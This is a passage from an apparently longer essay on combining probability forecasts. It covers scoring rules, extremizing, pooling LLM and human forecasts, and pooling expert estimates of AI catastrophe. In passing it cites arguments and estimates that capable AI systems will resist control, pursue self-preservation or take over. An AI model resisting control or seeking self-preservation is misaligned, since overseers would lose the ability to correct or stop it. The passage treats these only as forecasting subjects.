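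Most tests therefore use the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if not). Some also use the logarithmic score from earlier, with its sign reversed so that lower is better for both. Always forecasting 50% gives a Brier score of 0.25 and a logarithmic score of 0.69. The logarithmic score penalizes confident wrong forecasts much more heavily.

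### From trivia to geopolitics

In 1978 David Seaver asked 11 groups of four people 100 general-knowledge questions and found that averaging their probabilities did about as well as averaging their log odds. The individual probabilities lay between 5% and 95%, a range in which the two averages are usually close. For example, probabilities of 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% have an arithmetic mean of 75% and a geometric pool of 77%.

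Satopää, Baron and colleagues (2014), in *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model*, used a much larger crowd of more than 1,300 people forecasting 69 geopolitical events. Their rule extremizes the combined forecast, pushing it away from 50%, by multiplying the average log odds by a single number. It had the best Brier score of the rules they compared. Without extremizing, the geometric pool still beat the arithmetic mean and the median, although some more complex rules did better.

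The factor that gave the best Brier score was somewhere between 1.161 and 3.921, a range wide enough to turn an average of 70% into anything from 73% to 97%. In the correlation formula for a large crowd, the two ends correspond to correlations of 0.86 and 0.26. The factor has to be fitted to outcomes, and there were only 69 of those, even though there were more than 1,300 forecasters.

In *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators*, Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues later applied many pooling methods to geopolitical tournaments and separated the improvement into less bias, less noise and better use of information. Simple averaging worked almost entirely by reducing noise, while prediction markets and Bayesian methods improved all three. The averaging result fits the earlier argument that an average doesn't add up people's separate evidence.

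### Hundreds of questions on Metaculus

Metaculus, a public forecasting site, provides many more outcomes. The table shows how four rules did on 847 yes-or-no questions that had resolved by 2021. A typical question had about 80 forecasters. In the weighted columns, recent forecasts count for more.

| Rule | Brier, weighted | Log, weighted | Brier, unweighted | Log, unweighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
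| Arithmetic mean | 0.122 | 0.392 | 0.138 | 0.438 |
| Median | 0.121 | 0.380 | 0.134 | 0.417 |
| Geometric | 0.116 | 0.370 | 0.130 | 0.409 |
| Geometric, extremized by 2.5 | 0.115 | 0.386 | 0.131 | 0.430 |

The geometric pool beat the median, and the median beat the arithmetic mean, on both scores and with either weighting. The order was the same on the latest 330 questions, but the gaps were smaller, with Brier scores of 0.090, 0.091 and 0.094. These comparisons share data and have no standard errors, so the consistent order is weaker evidence than it appears. Giving more weight to recent forecasts improved the scores more than switching from the arithmetic mean to the geometric pool did.

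Extremizing by 2.5 didn't clearly help. It slightly improved the weighted Brier score but worsened the logarithmic score in both cases. This may be because the Metaculus crowd was underconfident in its early years and became less so.

A later test on 899 questions used the smaller factor that Neyman and Roughgarden derived for the worst case, which is about 1.7 for crowds of this size. Extremizing away from 50% by this factor lowered the weighted Brier score from 0.116 to 0.111 and the logarithmic score from 0.370 to 0.351. A factor of 1.55, fitted to the same questions, did about equally well. So at least part of the problem with the factor of 2.5 was that it was too large.

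Moving the baseline from 50% to 36%, the share of questions that had resolved "yes", helped just as much. Extremizing away from 36% gave scores of 0.106 and 0.340, the best of any method in the test.

This last result relies on hindsight, since nobody knew the 36% figure until the questions had resolved. The running rate of "yes" answers had mostly stayed between 28% and 37%, so a forecaster at the time could have guessed reasonably. But a frequency across unrelated questions is only a rough substitute for the forecasters' baseline on each question.

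A single bad source can also distort a geometric pool, as Mennen warned. Neyman and Roughgarden (2022), in *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses*, point out that if one expert says 0.1% and another says 50%, the geometric pool is about 3%, while the arithmetic mean is about 25%. If the event happens, their logarithmic scores are 3.5 and 1.4 (lower is better). When experts can be arbitrarily wrong, no method of learning the weights from past results is guaranteed to do nearly as well as the best fixed weights. But if the experts are well calibrated, there is a method whose expected shortfall per question shrinks towards zero as the number of questions grows.

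### Newer tests with people

Recent work with human forecasters has mostly compared the mean with the median. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a report on a forecasting system built from language models, reports Brier scores for both on 498 questions from *ForecastBench* (2024), a benchmark that compares human and AI forecasts. For members of the public, who gave about 49 answers per question, the median scored 0.145 and the mean 0.159. For superforecasters, who have excellent track records and gave about eight answers per question, the median scored 0.111 and the mean 0.112.

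Careless or eccentric answers probably explain the difference between the two groups. A few of them can move the mean a long way but hardly affect the median. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) also found that the median generally did better in groups of 30 tournament forecasters. Keeping only the 20 or 10 forecasters who ranked highest on various measures of quality improved the mean more easily than the median. The median's advantage therefore depends on the forecasters, and it nearly vanishes when they are skilled.

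### Pools of language models

Asking one system the same question several times and averaging the answers helps, because the answers differ partly by chance and averaging reduces that variation. On the same 498 questions, a single run of the system in *AIA Forecaster* scored 0.1182, the mean of ten runs scored 0.1140 and the median 0.1138. On a separate set of questions, most of the gain came from the first five runs.

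The choice between averages has mattered little when the models are reasonably good. *ForecastBench* pooled its three best models and obtained 0.197 with the median and 0.194 with the geometric pool. Two standard errors on each score came to about 0.023, far more than the gap of 0.003. (A question-by-question comparison could be more precise, because both rules faced the same questions.)

With overconfident models, averaging probabilities can be much safer. Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, asked 15 models about questions from Manifold, a play-money prediction market, without letting them search the internet. For the ten larger models, on 94 questions that resolved after all the models' training data ended, the arithmetic mean scored 0.312, the median 0.343 and the geometric pool 0.360, where lower is better. All three are worse than 0.25, the score for always saying 50%. The arithmetic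 mean probably did best because it stayed closest to 50%.

Douven also trained two rules on 160 earlier questions. A logistic regression, which gives each model its own weight, scored 0.241 on the 94 new questions, and a neural network scored 0.264. Both beat the arithmetic mean of all 15 models, which scored 0.313. The network did better than the mean on 62 of the 94 questions, which would rarely happen by chance. The regression did better on only 46, but on some of those it did much better.

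Douven attributes the improvement to differences between the models' errors. The regression tended to give larger weights to models whose errors were less like the other models' errors, with a correlation of 0.48, while the weights had almost no relation to the models' accuracy. With only 15 models, a correlation of that size could be due to chance. Avoiding extreme probabilities may also explain part of the improvement. A simple formula based on the difference between two models' forecasts scored 0.243, and its probabilities always fall between 27% and 73%.

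A pool can also look better than it is on old questions, because its models may have seen the answers in training. The arithmetic mean of the five small models had a Brier score 36% higher than that of the ten larger ones on Douven's original 208 questions, but only 9% higher on the 94 clean questions.

Extremizing has had mixed results with language models. In *AIA Forecaster*, multiplying the log odds of the mean forecast by √3 lowered the Brier score from 0.1140 to 0.1076. Starting from the geometric pool instead gave 0.1085, so extremizing mattered much more than the choice of average. But *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) applied the same factor to another set of pooled model forecasts and raised the score from 0.1517 to 0.1542. Extremizing also made contradictions worse. If a model gives both an event and its opposite 60%, the factor raises both to 67%.

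Some of the benefit of pooling seems to come from combining different forecasts. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2026) tested whether correcting the confidence of one weaker model could do as well as pooling a pair. The best corrected model matched or beat the best pair in only 2 of 16 comparisons.

A pool can also combine a model with people. Across 322 questions from a busy prediction market, each asked at five dates, the system in *AIA Forecaster* scored 0.126 and the market price scored 0.111 (lower is better). A weighted average that gave the system about a third of the weight scored 0.106, better than either source alone.

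A pool doesn't always beat its best member. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) tested 20 models and human experts on predicting which new ventures would succeed, before anyone knew the results. Every large pool did worse than the best single model, and so did combining that model with the best human. These pools combined rankings rather than probabilities, and nobody could have been sure beforehand which model would be best. Even so, equal weights are a poor choice when some members are much weaker than others.

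### How correlated are the models' errors?

Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, gave 568 resolved Metaculus questions to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which newer models have since overtaken. The average correlation between different models' errors (forecast minus outcome) was 0.77, compared with the 0.1 to 0.3 that Spiro cites as typical for human forecasters. Spiro concludes that the three models work as "a single oracle with noise".

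The figure of 0.77 is less striking than it looks, and using it as r in the formula for d would be a mistake. Everyone's error on a question is measured against the same outcome, so errors are correlated even when the evidence is independent. For example, two people who always say 50% have perfectly correlated errors, though neither has looked at any evidence.

To calculate how large this effect is, suppose two well-calibrated forecasters have independent evidence and the same Brier score B, and half of the questions resolve "yes".

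1. Their average error is −2B on questions that resolve "yes" and +2B on those that resolve "no".
2. The covariance of their errors is therefore 4B², and the variance of each person's errors is B.
3. The correlation is 4B²/B = 4B.

The three models scored between 0.16 and 0.18, and independent, well-calibrated forecasters of similar accuracy would show a correlation of about 0.7. The models weren't perfectly calibrated, since all three overestimated the chance of "yes", and the questions may not have split evenly between "yes" and "no". Even so, most of the 0.77 correlation could arise without any shared evidence. More accurate forecasters also tend to show a lower correlation, so the contrast with people proves little unless the two groups are equally accurate.

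There are better reasons to expect overlap. The models learn from much of the same text, and they share a tendency to mistakenly say "yes" that pooling these three can't remove. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) cites two 2025 studies that found correlated errors across different models, with stronger correlations for more capable models.

In *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026) looked at how this affects the choice of models. They had five forecasting models and could use five forecasts per question, with no more than three from one model. They scored all 101 possible combinations on 113 Metaculus questions, using a scale where always saying 50% earns 0 points and perfect foresight earns 100. The best combination used a specially trained model twice, and Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4 once each.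 Excluding Grok 4 lowered the score by 1.7 points, while excluding GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered it by less than 0.1. Grok 4 was only third in accuracy on its own, but its forecasts were less similar to those of the other models.

These gaps are small for 113 questions, and they have no confidence intervals. Aitchison and colleagues also chose the best combination using the same questions they scored it on. Their result fits the earlier calculation that one independent expert can add more than ten similar ones do, but it doesn't show that Grok 4 would be the best addition on new questions.

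Pooling forecasts of COVID-19 cases in the United States reduced error much less than pooling independent forecasts would have. According to *Not All Accuracy Is Equal* (2025), the typical model's error was 13% smaller than a simple baseline's, and the pool's was 34% smaller. The paper estimates that with unbiased models and independent errors, the pool's error would have been 97% smaller. That seems too high, because averaging independent errors reduces their typical size only by the square root of the number of models. For 28 models, this gives about 84%. If the models were unbiased and equally good, averaging two with independent errors would have produced a smaller error than the actual pool did.

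### Using a fitted factor on another panel

An extremizing factor fitted to past questions reflects both how much the forecasters' evidence overlapped and how well they judged its strength. Tammet and colleagues show that if two people have independent evidence but both exaggerate their log odds by a factor of 2, ordinary geometric pooling gives the right answer. It is also right for two people who have identical evidence and judge it correctly. The fitted factor is 1 in both cases. If the first two people stopped exaggerating, their factor would rise to 2, even though the overlap in their evidence had not changed.

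The best factor can differ between groups that answer the same questions. In *AIA Forecaster*, it was 1.72 for the superforecasters and 2.27 for the AI system. A factor fitted to one set of questions may also work less well on another. When the researchers fitted it to a different benchmark, the score was 0.1104 (lower is better), compared with 0.1071 when they fitted it to other questions from the same benchmark. Using √3 without any fitting gave 0.1076, which was better than fitting to the different benchmark.

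A single system may need different corrections for different subjects. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) adds a separate adjustment for each of nine question sources. Its model tended to be overconfident on questions from one prediction market and underconfident on questions from a database of economic statistics.

The tests are particularly uninformative about rare events. The Metaculus comparisons kept every forecast between 1% and 99%, and the Brier score barely differs between very small probabilities. In *AIA Forecaster*, most of the gain from extremizing came from forecasts of 20% to 40% and 60% to 80%.

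An extremizing factor can do well on hundreds of ordinary questions and still be badly wrong for rare ones. Suppose a panel's average is 1% and the factor is 1.73. Extremizing away from 50% gives 0.035%, but if the experts' real baseline was 0.1%, extremizing away from that gives 5.2%, about 150 times as much. Even if 5.2% is correct, using 0.035% instead would add less than 0.003 to the expected Brier score, and it would take about 300 independent questions of this kind for the expected difference to reach two standard errors.

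The crowds in these tests also differ from a panel of specialists. Thousands of people who follow the news in different countries may each notice something the others missed, while specialists in a small field often read the same papers and attend the same conferences. Suppose a large panel of such specialists has moved from a baseline of 5% to an average of 20%. Applying a factor of 1.73 from a public crowd gives a pooled probability of 44%, but if the correlation between the specialists' evidence is 0.9, the right factor is 1.11, which gives 23%.

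## Pooling expert estimates of AI catastrophe

Estimates of the chance that AI will cause a global catastrophe this century run from zero to more than 50%. Nobody has a track record on such questions, so we can't fit an extremizing factor to past outcomes. To combine the estimates into a single number, we have to look at which question the experts answered, what they had read, and how much of their evidence overlaps.

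### Recent surveys

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a survey of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public that ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. The respondents belong to the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which answers new questions in waves. The institute asked them how likely AI is to directly cause a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of the world's population within five years.

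It included questions about two hypothetical scenarios. In the slow scenario, AI is only a capable assistant to human workers, while in the rapid one it can match or surpass the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. The last row of the table, from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), gives the experts' answers when no scenario was specified.

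| Median expert | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| No scenario | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |

A median doesn't show how much experts disagree. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that on the panel's earlier questions about AI, about half of the total variation in forecasts came from differences between experts, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty. Panel members also write down their reasons, and the institute publishes summaries, so members can read each other's arguments between waves.

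The largest survey of AI researchers is an older one, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), in which Grace, Stewart and colleagues surveyed 2,778 people who had published in leading AI journals and conferences. One question was how likely AI advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", with no deadline. The median of the 1,321 answers was 5% and the mean was 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). A mean that far above the median implies a long tail of high answers.

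The survey also asked about extinction in other ways. In the journal version, Grace and co-authors report that between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. These answers date from 2023. AI Impacts, which runs the survey, repeated it in 2024, but its *FAQ* still listed the 2024 results as "coming soon" in October 2025.

Expert estimates can vary widely. In a survey, 59 people who had attended a February 2026 meeting for leaders in the field of existential risk estimated the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100 from any cause. Their median estimate was 25% and the mean was 34%. The middle half of the answers ran from 14% to 50%, and the full range was 5% to 95%. Some respondents answered after reading memos that other attendees had written for the meeting.

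The Forecasting Research Institute now also collects forecasts from AI models. In September 2026, the median forecast of four models for the same 10% catastrophe was 0.47% by 2030, 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100. The 2050 forecasts ran from 1.5% to 7.5%. Since the median of four numbers lies halfway between the middle two, three of the forecasts must have been at least 4.5%, and only Opus 5's, at 1.5%, was much lower. These figures imply an arithmetic mean of about 5.3% for 2050 and a geometric pool of about 4.5%. The models were trained on much of the same text, which may include published surveys of experts, so multiplying their odds by the experts' odds would be a mistake.

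### A tournament and a debate

Two earlier projects tested whether discussion would bring people's estimates closer together. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022, 169 superforecasters and subject experts earned rewards for accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments, which gave them a reason to read and answer each other's arguments.

They still disagreed. Digital Watch's *Why are superforecasters more optimistic than experts on the AI apocalypse?* gives the medians for 2100.

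| | AI kills at least 10% of people within five years | AI causes human extinction |
|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 12% | 3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.1% | 0.38% |

Individual estimates varied much more than the medians. Seven participants gave extinction from AI a probability of exactly zero. Among the rest, the middle 90% of answers ran from about one in a million to 37%. The seven zeros would make the geometric pool of all the answers zero, but they barely affect the median.

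The superforecasters' estimates also depended on how soon they expected powerful AI. According to *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*, they more than quadrupled their probability of extinction by 2100 when told to assume that artificial general intelligence or similarly transformative AI would arrive by 2070.

Later results give no reason to prefer either group. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall on the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. If the two medians are weighted equally, the probability of a catastrophe that kills at least 10% of humanity is 7.1% when averaging probabilities and 5.1% when averaging log odds. However, accuracy over three years may be weak evidence of accuracy about 2100.

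*Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes the second project, which was smaller and more intensive, with 22 participants chosen because they disagreed. The concerned participants, all subject experts, gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, while the sceptics, mostly superforecasters, gave 0.12%. "Existential catastrophe" covered extinction and a collapse of population or economic output lasting at least a million years. The two sides worked together to find questions whose answers would change their minds, but neither moved far towards the other.

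If we treat the two sides as two experts, the arithmetic mean is 10%, the geometric pool is 1.7%, and upco gives 0.03%. The highest figure is more than 300 times the lowest, and we can't tell from the discussion which one to use.

### Five experts and one number

Suppose five experts put the probability of the same catastrophe at 2%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50%.

| Rule | Pooled probability |
|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 17.4% |
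| Median | 10% |
| Geometric | 11.1% |
| Upco | 0.003% |

The expert at 50% contributes 10 of the 17.4 percentage points in the arithmetic mean. The geometric pool is more sensitive than the mean to low estimates. If the lowest estimate were 0.01% instead of 2%, the mean would fall only to 17.0%, but the geometric pool would fall to 4.1%. The median would not change.

Upco gives a probability far below the lowest of the five forecasts because it treats every forecast below 50% as evidence against a catastrophe. But most people would consider a catastrophe very unlikely before hearing any arguments, and an expert who moves from 1% to 10% has found arguments for it.

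The factor d multiplies the experts' average movement away from the baseline. We can use its formula to calculate what the panel's estimates imply for different baselines and correlations.

| Baseline | Fully shared evidence (d = 1) | r = 0.9 (d = 1.09) | r = 0.5 (d = 1.67) | Independent evidence (d = 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 11% | 13% | 40% | over 99.9% |
| 5% | 11% | 12% | 18% | 80% |
| 10% | 11% | 11% | 12% | 16% |
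| 20% | 11% | 10% | 7% | 0.8% |

In the top right corner, five people who all put the risk at 50% or less combine to near certainty. From a baseline of 1%, their likelihood ratios are about 2, 5, 11, 25 and 99, which together multiply the odds by about 280,000. Multiplying them is correct if each expert has found something that none of the others know about. If the formula gives this answer for a real panel on AI risk, it is probably because the experts have read the same things.

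The baseline matters even with a moderate correlation. At r = 0.5, lowering the baseline from 10% to 1% raises the combined probability from 12% to 40%, and lowering it to 0.1% raises it to 76%. AI catastrophe has no obvious baseline, because no comparable event has ever happened and a person who tries to set aside every argument about AI may have no basis for a number.

The spread of the forecasts is evidence about r. In the normal model behind the formula, the experts differ only because of the evidence they don't share. The variance of the five log odds is about 2.2, so s²(1−r) should be about 2.2. If r were 0.9, s² would be 22. The mean movement is half of s², so a typical expert's evidence would multiply or divide the odds by about 60,000. But from a baseline of 1%, even the expert at 50% has multiplied the odds by only 99.

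So the model doesn't fit five people who share nearly all their evidence and still disagree this much. Either they have a lot of separate evidence, or some of them have misjudged the strength of the evidence they share, which the formula assumes nobody does. If the experts are interpreting the same evidence differently, a d near 1 is a compromise between their interpretations, and we can't derive it from the correlation alone.

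### Same arguments, different readings

Much of the disagreement about AI catastrophe seems to come from interpretation rather than private information. The main arguments are public, and people who have spent months discussing them with each other still disagree widely. In the 2026 panel, the Forecasting Research Institute found that optimists and pessimists both expected faster progress to raise the risk, because society would have less time to adapt. The two groups disagreed about whether a disaster could kill a tenth of humanity before smaller ones led governments to act.

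This favours a d near 1. If five experts have weighed the same argument and one finds it convincing, the combined opinion should reflect all five judgments without counting the argument five times.

One reason to go somewhat above 1 is that not everyone has read every public argument. In a separate survey of AI experts, only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that advanced AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same intermediate goals, such as self-preservation. The least concerned participants were the least familiar with such ideas. Their estimates may be low partly because they haven't considered some arguments, rather than because they considered and rejected them.

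Some experts may also have unpublished results. *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'* (McGreevy, 2026) reports an estimate for the next decade from someone working inside a leading AI company. The researcher was responding to a colleague who had resigned and accused the company of acting irresponsibly. The median expert on the 2026 panel gave a less severe event a 2% chance by 2050. Anyone who gives extinction more than 10% within a decade must give the panel's event at least as much by 2050. If private evidence alone explained the difference from the panel's 2%, its likelihood ratio would have to be more than 5.

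An employee may well have seen test results that strong, but we can't tell from the estimate. Someone with no private evidence could give the same figure because they find the public arguments more convincing.

Suppose the public evidence supports a 5% probability of AI catastrophe, nine outside experts say 5%, and a tenth has seen unpublished results with a likelihood ratio of 4 and says 17%. If the tenth expert has read the results correctly, 17% is the right answer for the whole group. Geometric pooling gives 5.7%, because it gives the unpublished results a tenth of their weight.

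Multiplying is risky in the other direction because it can count the same evidence twice. If a second employee of the same company has seen the same results and also says 17%, starting at 5% and applying both updates gives 46%, although there is only one set of results. We should usually treat experts at the same company as a group with shared evidence and count their private evidence once.

### Who answers

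No pooling rule can correct for a poorly chosen group of respondents. The Harvard survey in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* asked an audience a question similar to one AI researchers had answered in an earlier survey. The audience's mean answer before the event was 50.5%, compared with 16.2% for the researchers. The paper attributes the difference partly to the audience having chosen to attend, and also mentions changes to the wording and response format and more than two years of progress in AI between the surveys.

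Selection can be less visible when it happens through people declining to take part. The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich declined the AI Impacts survey because of how it framed the subject, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. If people who doubt that AI could cause extinction are more likely to decline, the remaining answers will be too high. AI Impacts argues that misunderstandings have led people to underestimate how robust the survey's methods are.

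In the persuasion tournament, 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, where AI risk is a common topic, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Part of the gap between the two groups' estimates may therefore have existed before the experts studied the question.

How experts are selected affects how strong their estimates are as evidence. Suppose a meeting admits only people who already put the risk above 10%. Everyone there will say more than 10% whether or not a catastrophe is coming, so their saying it has a likelihood ratio of 1. Their specific reasons may still be good evidence, but the number of people who repeat the estimate adds nothing. Critics of the February 2026 survey similarly complained that the organisers had invited people who partly shared an outlook, given them memos,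 and then polled them. An organiser accepted that the meeting selected for concern about existential risk but thought the memos had less influence than the critics suggested.

Averaging at least keeps the pooled estimate within the range of the selected experts' estimates. If we multiply their likelihood ratios, each additional expert from the same circle moves the result further from the baseline. It is safer to pool within each community first and then across communities, with weights that don't depend on how many experts come from each.

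### Different catastrophes

Some apparent disagreement about the risk of AI catastrophe arises because experts are asked about different events. In the 2026 panel, the median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The same experts gave 2% for a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity by that date.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) uses a threshold between these two. It reports a late 2025 Delphi study, in which 272 experts answered in several rounds. Participants in such studies usually see a summary of the group's answers before revising their own. The experts gave 18 of 24 risks more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030, assuming business as usual. "Catastrophic" could mean more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses. A tenth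 of humanity is about 800 million people, so these figures don't contradict a 0.3% chance of the larger event by 2030.

"Disempowerment" and "loss of control" are harder to define. One person at the February 2026 meeting put the chance of extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which might not be bad. Another didn't count a future as disempowerment if human preferences still had a major influence on it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* reports that respondents were very confident that AI will operate outside human control within ten years. Operating outside human control could include a system that escapes and does little harm.

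One person's view can produce very different numbers depending on which event they are asked about. One AI safety researcher gives a 35% chance of AI taking over within ten years and largely accepts a colleague's estimate that a takeover would lead to extinction about a quarter of the time. That implies about a 9% chance of extinction by this route. Pooling the 35% with someone else's 5% for extinction would treat answers to two different questions as a disagreement. Before combining the estimates, we need to convert them to the same event or ask the experts again about a single event.

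### Separate routes

A catastrophe can happen in several ways, so we also have to decide whether to pool experts' estimates of the total probability or of each route separately. The total depends heavily on how much the routes overlap. If the 18 risks in the Delphi study were independent and each had exactly a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophic outcome would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85%. If all 18 described the same few disasters, it could be as low as 10%.

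Experts disagree about how to separate one route to catastrophe from another. In the 2026 panel, some thought AI was becoming so involved in every possible catastrophe that it was hard to imagine one without it, while others saw the main non-AI dangers as substantial risks in their own right. Two experts could therefore expect the same pandemic and put it in different categories.

Multiplying likelihood ratios for the total can also give a wrong answer, for the reason we saw when pooling merged outcomes. Suppose there are two independent routes to catastrophe, each with a 1% chance, for a total of about 2%. One argument raises the first route to 10%, and another does the same for the second. Either argument alone raises the total to 10.9%, which is a likelihood ratio of 6. Multiplying the starting odds by 6 twice gives 42%, but with both routes at 10%, the total is only 19%. This is because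 accepting either argument lowers the other's likelihood ratio for the total, even though they concern different routes.

It often helps to pool the experts' probabilities for a question that their final estimates depend on. Suppose two experts agree that AI progress will be either rapid or slow, and that the chance of catastrophe is 5% if it is rapid and 1% if it is slow. One gives rapid progress a 20% chance and the other gives it 80%, so their probabilities of catastrophe are 1.8% and 4.2%. If they started from even odds on rapid progress and have independent evidence about it, their combined probability of rapid progress is 50%, which makes the probability of catastrophe 3%. Multiplying their odds of catastrophe directly gives a probability of 0.08%, far below the 1% that both experts assign even if progress is slow.

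### Pooling argument by argument

These problems suggest collecting more than a final probability from each expert. The following procedure combines reporting likelihood ratios with dividing out whatever the experts share.

1. Fix the event, the deadline and the list of routes. The routes must not overlap, so a disaster that fits two of them needs a rule that assigns it to one. Carry out the remaining steps separately for each route.
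2. Ask each expert for a baseline, meaning their probability on agreed background information alone, and for the likelihood ratio of each argument or piece of evidence they have used. If the baselines differ, pool them geometrically.
3. Record which experts have used which arguments. Each expert's baseline odds multiplied by their likelihood ratios should give their own forecast. If they don't, the expert has left something out or has counted something twice.
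4. Count each shared argument once. Take the geometric mean of the likelihood ratios from everyone who has considered it, and leave out anyone who hasn't.
5. Multiply the results across arguments only if they are independent once we know whether the catastrophe happens. Combine dependent arguments into one and ask for a single ratio.
6. Repeat the calculation for several baselines and several assumptions about which arguments overlap, and report the whole range.

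The geometric mean in step 4 treats evidence for and against catastrophe alike. If one expert gives an argument a ratio of 4 and another gives it 1/4, the two ratios are equally strong in opposite directions, and their geometric mean is 1. Their arithmetic mean is about 2.1 in favour of catastrophe, but it would favour safety by the same amount if we had asked for the ratios in favour of safety instead.

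Averaging the likelihood ratios makes sense for public arguments, because everyone can read and judge them. When only one person has the evidence, we accept that person's likelihood ratio, as Dietrich does with the juror who noticed a suspicious smile.

Suppose three experts agree on a baseline of 2% for one route to catastrophe. All of them have considered the same two published arguments, and the third has also seen unpublished test results.

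| | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capable AI systems will resist control | 2 | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| Early disasters will lead governments to act | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Unpublished test results | not seen | not seen | 3 | 3 |
| Probability of catastrophe | 1% | 4% | 33% | 11% |

The pooled odds are 1/49 × 4 × 1/2 × 3 = 6/49, a probability of 11%. Geometric pooling of the three final forecasts would give 5.6%, because it gives the test results only a third of their weight. Multiplying the baseline odds by all three experts' movements from the baseline would give 33%, because that counts both published arguments three times.

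The test results might not be independent of the first argument. Perhaps the tests confirmed only what the argument had already led the experts to expect. In the extreme case, the results add nothing and we should leave them out.

| Baseline | Test results independent | Test results add nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5.7% | 2.0% |
| 2% | 10.9% | 3.9% |
| 5% | 24% | 9.5% |

Here a higher baseline gives a higher answer, unlike for the panel of five, because the experts reported the strength of their evidence and not only their final forecasts. The answers in the table range widely, from 2% to 24%, but much less than those for the panel of five, which ranged from under 1% to over 99.9%.

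### Where the procedure can fail

Experts may be unable to say what they would believe if they had never heard a particular argument. Someone who has worked on AI risk for ten years because of one argument can't easily recover the opinion they would hold without it. They may instead pick a plausible baseline and adjust the likelihood ratios until they produce the forecast they already had. The check in step 3 can't detect this, because the baseline and ratios will match the forecast. If every expert does this, the procedure only adds detail to their original forecasts, and that detail depends on a baseline nobody holds.

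Asking people before and after they hear an argument, as the Harvard survey did with its audience, avoids relying on memory. However, this measures how persuasive the argument is to newcomers, which may not match its strength as evidence.

Another option is to ask experts about evidence that doesn't exist yet. An expert at 10% who would move to 20% if a particular safety test failed has given that failure a likelihood ratio of 2.25. We can also check whether such answers are consistent. If the expert thinks the test has a 25% chance of failing, their probability should fall to 6.7% if it passes, because the two possible new probabilities, weighted by their chances, must average 10%. In one project, researchers interviewed 21 AI experts and 3 superforecasters to find 75 questions whose answers would change people's views about AI risk. Eight superforecasters judged the resulting questions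 that resolve in 2030 to be, on average, nine times as informative about extinction by 2100 as popular AI questions on forecasting sites. This method works for future evidence but doesn't remove the old arguments from anyone's current forecast.

It isn't clear what the likelihood ratio of an argument means. A dice roll has a definite probability under each hypothesis, but a clever advocate might have written an equally convincing argument if the danger were not real. In that case, the argument's existence has a likelihood ratio of 1. Its survival through years of criticism may be evidence, if bad arguments usually don't survive. Two experts can give an argument different ratios because they disagree about its logic or about how reliable this kind of criticism is, and the geometric mean doesn't distinguish between these disagreements.

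Small errors also build up. If an expert lists ten arguments for catastrophe and overstates each ratio by 20%, the combined odds are about six times too high. An expert who overstates nothing but splits one argument into three parts can inflate the odds as much, if we treat the parts as independent. The result therefore depends heavily on how the arguments are merged in step 5, and two careful people may merge them differently.

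Collecting likelihood ratios also takes a lot of work. Five experts who assess ten arguments for each of three routes have to give 150 ratios in total. Half of the experts in the persuasion tournament dropped out of a demanding exercise. If a longer one keeps only the most committed, it may provide better information about experts' reasons but from a less representative panel.
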